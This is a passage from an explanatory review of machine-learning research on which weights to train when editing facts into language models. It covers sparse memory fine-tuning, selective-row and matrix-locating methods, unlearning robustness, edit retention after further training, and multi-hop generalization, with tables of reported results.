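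[c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, the sum runs over all slots, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those that read slot i at least once. The background is 1,000 random batches of general pretraining text. The model can store these counts, since they don't change during fine-tuning.

Suppose a batch about the Eiffel Tower makes 500,000 reads, including 1,000 from each of two slots. Ranking by use ties the slots, since each accounts for 0.002 of the reads. But one slot, perhaps involved in phrases like "is located in", also appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches, while the other appears in only 9.

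| Slot | Share of reads | Background batches | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.002 | 900 | log(1001/901) = 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| Rare | 0.002 | 9 | log(1001/10) = 4.606 | 0.0092 |

The rare slot scores about 44 times as high. Suppose a third slot took 2% of the batch's reads but appeared in every background batch. It would rank far above both by use, but its TF-IDF score would be zero.

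The method then trains the t slots with the highest scores, choosing them afresh for each batch. All the slots that a token reads still contribute to the model's output, so the mask must block gradients without changing any values. The researchers replace the memory table M with

M·m + stop(M) − stop(M·m)

where m is 1 for chosen slots and 0 for the rest, and stop() passes a value through but blocks its gradient. For a chosen slot, the last two terms cancel in value, which leaves M with its normal gradient. For any other slot, only stop(M) remains, so the value is still M but the gradient is zero.

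### A thousand facts in sequence

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, which they rewrote as statements. The model learned the facts one after another, with each batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it with the original questions, which is harder than having it repeat a training sentence. To measure forgetting, they used other benchmarks, including NaturalQuestions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. F1 measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer.

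| Method | Drop in NaturalQuestions F1 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning, 500 slots per batch | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Its 500 slots contain 512,000 weights, less than 0.05% of the model.

These percentages are relative to a low starting point, an F1 of about 0.14 for the ordinary model. The methods also differed in more than the choice of weights. Full fine-tuning and LoRA ran on an ordinary model, while the sparse method ran on one pretrained with a memory layer, which started with more knowledge. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks weights slightly at each step, worked best for full fine-tuning and LoRA, but plain gradient descent (SGD) worked best for the sparse method. That makes sense, because Adam's momentum can keep changing a memory slot after the mask has dropped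 it.

Switching the other methods to SGD didn't close the gap with the sparse method. At low learning rates, full fine-tuning learned nothing, with a TriviaQA F1 of 0.36. At the highest rate that still worked, it reached 0.65, but its NaturalQuestions F1 fell to 0.01. The sparse method passed 0.7 on TriviaQA. It also forgot less than the others when all three used AdamW, so the optimizer accounts for only part of the gap.

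The researchers ran a second test on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, using 10,000 slots per batch. Full fine-tuning and LoRA matched the sparse method on questions about those passages but again caused more forgetting.

### The matched-size control on slots

The more informative comparison uses only the memory model, which Lin and colleagues trained in three ways: updating every slot that a batch accessed, only the t slots it accessed most often, or only the t slots with the highest TF-IDF scores.

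Training only the top t slots ranked by TF-IDF taught the model about as much as training every slot it had read, and caused less forgetting. Training the same number of slots ranked by raw use also taught the model about as much, but caused more forgetting than the TF-IDF ranking, so changing fewer slots does not seem to fully explain the reduced forgetting. At 50 slots per batch, the gap between the two rankings grew on both new and old facts. The published comparison is a set of curves, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

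Both rankings were tested with the same model, training text, optimizer and number of trainable weights per batch, so subset size can't explain why one did better. It also makes sense that the choice of slots matters more when t is small, because the two lists overlap more as t grows, until both include every slot that the batch read.

Both rankings train the same number of slots per batch, but TF-IDF, the better method, may well have changed more weights over the whole run. Common slots come up in many batches, so ranking by raw use probably trains many of the same slots repeatedly, while TF-IDF spreads the changes over more of the memory. If no two batches chose the same slot, 1,000 batches at 500 slots each would change half of the memory. Lin and colleagues also don't report how far the values moved under each ranking.

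In another experiment, they changed only the background text that supplies n(i). Using NaturalQuestions gave results similar to those with general pretraining text. With the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more, because the score no longer steered training away from slots that other kinds of text rely on. The benefit therefore depends on identifying the slots other text uses, which supports the view that it comes from limiting overlap.

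There is also some evidence that the selected slots held the fact before training. For several facts, the researchers identified the slots that the model read both for every paraphrase and for the test question. There were typically 100 to 500 of these, and the slots that TF-IDF selected tended to be among them, often near the ends of names. For a question about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban lasted, 477 slots were common to all the wordings, but training 25 was enough for the model to answer. So TF-IDF finds slots that the model will read when answering the question, even though the question isn't used to select them. But the model has to read a trained slot to use its new value, whether or not that slot held the fact before.

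### Why this may not carry over to ordinary MLPs

The control can't show that a similar choice would work on the weights of an ordinary MLP. Pretraining with a memory layer encourages slots to specialize, and an edit doesn't change the slots that its prompt doesn't read. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron with a weak activation still contributes to the output, so freezing all but the best 500 columns would reduce the overlap between prompts without removing it. Counting the background batches that used an ordinary neuron would also require the editor to choose a cut-off for "used". Lin and colleagues also didn't compare their choice with random slots, which would have shown how much TF-IDF improves on an uninformed choice.

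In April 2026, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues replaced the MLPs in layers 8, 12 and 16 of an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with memory layers (*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*). This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching it 1,000 TriviaQA examples.

The sparse version learned quickly and kept its older abilities better than full fine-tuning, which learned little and got worse at school arithmetic. But the evidence is thin. The results appear only as curves, and the paper is inconsistent about the number of recovery examples (20,000 or 10,000) and the target task. It also doesn't compare against training the same number of slots chosen at random or by raw use.

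Goyal and colleagues did compare TF-IDF with a score based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If p is the slot's share of the batch's reads and b is its share of background use, the score is p·log(p/b). With their definition of b, this can be rewritten as

KL score = TF-IDF score + p·log(p·S/(N + 1))

where N is the number of background batches and S is the sum of n(i) + 1 over all slots. For two slots that the batch uses equally, both scores therefore give the same order. The extra term mostly favours slots that the batch reads heavily, which moves the KL ranking towards raw use. This may be why the KL version forgot slightly more on TriviaQA, though it did better than TF-IDF on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers attribute the result on TriviaQA to a "KL constraint" on the model, but the score only picks slots and doesn't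 constrain anything.

### Training the weights that matter least

TF-IDF combines how much the new fact uses a slot with how little other text uses it. Recent methods for ordinary models tend to use only one of these measurements. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, AAAI 2026) looks for weights that the model's general abilities don't depend on and trains those. It works on rows of the down-projection, each of which sets one number of the MLP's output. Like Dai and colleagues, it uses integrated gradients, but it scores each row by how much the row contributes to answers on a broad exam benchmark. It then trains the lowest-scoring rows, the same number in every layer.

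LoKI trained 30% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset that teaches models to call software functions. The model's overall task score was 58.93, compared with 58.32 for ordinary LoRA. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.23% with LoKI and 16.11% with LoRA. These are skills rather than single facts, but the paper includes a useful matched-size control, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to rank search results, training 10% of the rows each time.

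| Rows trained | Average fall on general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring, equal quota per layer | 8.86% |
| Lowest-scoring in the whole model | 30.48% |
| Highest-scoring in the whole model | 39.04% |

Choosing unimportant rows instead of important ones saved about 9 points. Spreading the same number of rows evenly over the layers saved another 22. The global rankings concentrate on certain layers, and Wang and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-scoring rows tend to be in the same layers. The table is therefore stronger evidence for spreading changes across layers than for picking the right rows. The paper doesn't test a random choice of rows with an equal quota per layer, which would show what the scores themselves add. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) compares its edits with random ones of the same size, but it changes the behavior of a small model and doesn't edit facts.

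### Deciding matrix by matrix

In *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) look instead for the matrices that matter most to the fact being edited. Their method, FiDAL, temporarily rescales each MLP matrix using two trainable vectors. It trains these vectors on the new fact for 60 steps and uses them to estimate each matrix's Fisher information. An existing editor then changes only the one or two matrices with the highest values.

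Xu and colleagues added this step to three editors in Qwen2.5-7B. UnKE is closest to restricted fine-tuning, because it trains all the weights of one layer by gradient descent.

| Editor | Aliases, usual layer | Aliases, with FiDAL | Other right answers kept, usual layer | Other right answers kept, with FiDAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 78.3 | 83.0 | 42.7 | 52.8 |
| UnKE | 76.8 | 82.1 | 48.6 | 61.1 |
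| AlphaEdit | 75.2 | 81.4 | 60.8 | 63.4 |

FiDAL improved all three editors on both measures, so its gains aren't simply a trade of one for the other. Allowing five matrices instead of one did produce the usual trade, raising the alias score from 82.1 to 83.5 but lowering the share of other answers preserved from 61.1 to 56.1.

The paper compares FiDAL with each editor's usual layer, which may be a poor choice for this model. Datta and colleagues found that one well-chosen layer was nearly as reliable as the best layer for each fact, so a single layer from a sweep might match FiDAL without probing. Random matrices of the same size would be a second useful control. The paper's comparisons across editors also need some care, because NSE, another editor that selects neurons, has identical scores for GPT-J and Llama 3 on several measures, which looks like a copying error.

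## Does training the components that recall a fact make edits more robust?

An edited model can pass the usual tests and still hold the old fact. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may complete the training sentence with "Rome" and handle close paraphrases, yet pick "Paris" in a multiple-choice question or return to "Paris" after a little more training. Almost any layer can learn the new completion, so if training the components that store a fact has an advantage, it should show up on these harder tests.

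### Looking a fact up and writing the answer out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They accepted Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but attributed this to the kind of localization it does. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, an approach they call output tracing. They suspected that it favours components that write out a fact the model has already recalled, so training those components could change one form of the answer and leave the old fact in the network. They looked instead for the MLPs that add the fact to the subject's vector, a step they call fact lookup.

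Their first dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's vectors at each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup components. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so for that dataset they first found the components that affect the output directly, then the MLPs that contribute most to the output through those components. Causal tracing mostly identified other components, often later MLPs, although it found some of the lookup MLPs in Gemma-2-9B.

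They then fine-tuned only the chosen components. The loss covered the new answers, plus other facts from the same dataset and ordinary text to limit damage. In one task they gave 16 or 64 athletes a random wrong sport, and in another they switched every player of one sport to golf. They also edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts.

### Changed formats, relearning and leftover knowledge

All the component sets did about equally well on the trained prompt. On multiple-choice questions about individual athletes, only the lookup edits carried over to any real extent, giving the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. The component sets differed little on the golf task. On CounterFact, lookup edits did best on multiple choice and caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts. They also did best on paraphrases, but random components did better when the researchers edited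 the facts in four successive groups.

A related experiment trained the models to stop giving the right sport for basketball players. The table shows how often they still gave it, in percent, and their accuracy on broad exam questions. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Components trained | Right sport, trained prompt | Right sport, multiple choice | Exam questions |
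|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The random components hardly learned the task, so their multiple-choice score is not evidence about robustness. Training the whole model came much closer to matching fact lookup than output tracing did. Multiple choice is also a weaker test here than for individual athletes, because every athlete to be forgotten played basketball and a model could score well just by avoiding that answer.

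In the relearning test, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after output-tracing edits and about 20% after lookup edits. But edits to the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs resisted relearning about as well as lookup edits. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% of the forgotten answers whichever components were edited, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

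Probes for leftover knowledge gave similar results. They recovered the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after output-tracing edits, and least well after fact-lookup edits. This is partly because training a late component can't change the vectors in earlier layers. The old fact does remain available to other parts of the model, but the probes would have found it after any late edit. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs again did about as well as fact lookup.

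### Were the component sets the same size?

Guo and colleagues chose cut-offs that gave the output-tracing, fact-lookup and random sets equal numbers of parameters, so the number of trainable weights can't explain why fact lookup beat causal tracing. The "all MLPs" and "whole model" sets were larger.

The sets were large, though. For 16 CounterFact edits, the paper lists 1.13 billion weights in the lookup set, about 19 times as many as in one Llama-3-8B down-projection. The causal-tracing set included 411 million of the same weights.

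The sets also differed in component type and depth, since output tracing could choose attention as well as MLPs and the lookup MLPs for sports were all in early layers. Random MLPs are a better control because they match the lookup set in size and type. Training the lookup set beat training random MLPs on multiple choice, but not clearly on relearning. Because the random MLPs are scattered over all depths, the multiple-choice advantage might come from training early layers in general. Training a block of MLPs of the same size at different depths would show whether the score peaks at the lookup layers or simply falls with depth.

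Learning rates are another possible cause. The researchers tuned them separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but trained the random MLPs at the rate chosen for fact lookup.

A further experiment matched the size of the edits more exactly by learning which weights to set to zero, instead of training them, and comparing the methods at equal numbers of zeroed weights. On the sports facts, edits to the fact-lookup components again carried over best to multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, the researchers found no significant differences between the methods on paraphrases or neighbouring facts. Zeroing weights differs from fine-tuning them, so this experiment supports the sports result only indirectly.

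### Tests where the storage place is known

Later work on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, is divided. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked as well as changing localized ones. This is consistent with how well the random sets resisted relearning, but not with the advantage that the fact-lookup components had on multiple-choice questions.

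In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose which weights would store the facts, so they didn't have to find them. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on invented people's personal details, and the data for each group of people could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then ran existing unlearning methods and measured whether the weights for the people to be forgotten changed more than the others. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method restricted to the right weights.

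The restricted method leaked the fewest addresses after an attempt to recover them by training on other people's details, although the best existing method was just as resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers. This suggests that knowing where a fact is stored can help to erase it. But the methods also had different training objectives, so running the simple method on an equal number of wrong weights would be a better control. Facts learned in ordinary pretraining may also be much more spread out.

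Other evidence points to overlap between representations as a factor. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the data and unlearning algorithms held fixed, models with more disentangled representations consistently forgot the target knowledge with less damage to their other knowledge.

### Where an edit sits after training

An edit also has to last through any later training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, such as web text or film reviews. They removed training text that mentioned the edited facts. For comparison, they tracked 100 unedited facts that the model already knew.

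Models generally lost edits more often than unedited facts. After further training on questions and answers, Llama-3-8B kept 37.4% of the edits made with ROME and 63.4% of those made by fine-tuning one layer's down-projection, compared with about 82% to 83% of the unedited facts.

To test whether it matters which layers are trained after an edit, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and then trained only a window of five layers. Retention was lowest when the window was centred on layer 10 and higher when it excluded that layer. In a second experiment, they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers above a threshold. With the threshold at layer 40, the edits lasted as well as the unedited facts.

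This shows where the new fact is stored, which may not be where the old one was. The researchers chose layer 10 to leave room for windows on either side, not because of tracing results. Unedited facts survived about equally well whichever window the researchers trained, which suggests that pretraining had spread those facts over many layers. Editing one layer can therefore concentrate a new fact there even if the old one was never concentrated in that layer.

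When a model lost an edit, it seldom returned to the old answer. In one example, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and after further training the model's top answer was Intel. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME had erased the old fact. But what remained of the edit may still have pushed the model away from "Microsoft" without pushing it clearly toward "Apple".

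Freezing the edited layers doesn't always protect an edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7B on CounterFact with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned different layers on other tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful edits.

| Layers fine-tuned afterwards | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.00 | 100.00 |
| All | 98.00 | 90.55 |
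| Edited layers only | 66.00 | 57.80 |
| Other layers only | 72.00 | 60.30 |

Training only the edited layers damaged the edits most, as in GPT-2 XL, but training only the other layers did nearly as much damage. Training all layers did the least. Cheng and colleagues explain that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more, which disturbs the edits more. An edit's effect also depends on the input to the edited matrix. If later training changes the layers below it, the vector for "Eiffel Tower" may no longer match the one the edit was fitted to. That could help explain why the edits in GPT-2 XL survived so well when only the top layers changed, since the edited layer and those below it stayed fixed.

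### Which layers must learn a fact for its consequences to follow

Multi-hop questions are another hard test. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, a model should answer that people in the tower's city speak Italian. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) examines which layers have to learn the new fact for this to work.

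They distinguished two cases. In one, the new fact is the first step of the reasoning. A model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" must work out which language people in Doe's city speak. In the other, the new fact is the second step. A model trained on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" must name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B on the new facts alone while freezing either its first 24 layers or its last 8. The table gives the average rank of the right consequence among the possible answers, where 0 is best.

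| Layers frozen | Consequence of a first-step fact | Consequence of a second-step fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whichever of the two groups of layers stayed frozen, but the trained layers determined which consequences it could infer. Having too few trainable weights can't explain this, because that should have hurt both kinds of consequence, and freezing the first 24 layers hurt only one and slightly helped the other. This is some of the clearest evidence that it matters which layers are trained in fine-tuning, although it concerns how the model can use a new fact, not where an old one was stored.

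The likely reason is that the model looks up Doe's city in the early-to-middle layers, at the tokens of the name, and then the language in the late layers, at the last token. A fact written only into the late layers is available too late for the first step. Feng and colleagues conclude that editors should write facts into every part of the network. This is a direct argument against restricting training to one layer if the consequences of the edited fact matter. It also suggests that the best layer for multi-hop questions, which Ge and colleagues found in the middle of LLaMA-7B, depends on which step an edit changes.

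The model must also have learned how to use facts stored in this way. Feng and colleagues used examples to teach models an invented rule linking cities to animals. The models applied the rule to new people only weakly if they had seen all its consequences before the underlying facts, but did much better if the facts came first or the two were mixed. Their explanation is that a model learns to extract a fact from its weights when it meets a consequence of something it already knows.

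Their results depended on the learning rate, and they report the rates at which the models drew consequences most reliably. Ranking a short list of answers is also easier than producing one. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) had models produce the answers and found that training every layer wasn't enough for them to reason reliably from edited facts. After LoRA fine-tuning across all layers, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B recalled nearly all their edited facts but answered only about 30% of questions in which the edited fact was the first step, compared with 51% to 54% with their original facts.

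Shi traced the failure to the vector that stands for the intermediate answer, such as "the city of the Eiffel Tower". The second step uses this vector from the middle layers on, and after ordinary fine-tuning it was no closer to the model's usual vector for "Rome" than before. Shi therefore added a term to the loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's vector for a phrase such as "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and e is the original model's vector for "Rome" in the neutral sentence "This is about Rome". Both come from the layer where the second step finishes using the intermediate answer. Another term kept the vectors for a few other subjects unchanged. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, and the models kept more neighbouring facts than they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

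The edited weights were in the same layers in both cases, so the gain came from the training objective. Localization still helped by identifying which vector to train towards "Rome" and at which layer. Without the extra loss, AlphaEdit, which writes facts into early MLPs at the subject, answered 46% to 53% of questions in which the edited fact was the first step, but only 2% to 12% of those in which it was the second. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness after freezing the late layers.

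Shi trained all layers together, so it is unclear whether the new loss would work if only one layer were trained. It couldn't work if that layer were above the one where the two vectors are compared, because changing it would not affect either vector.
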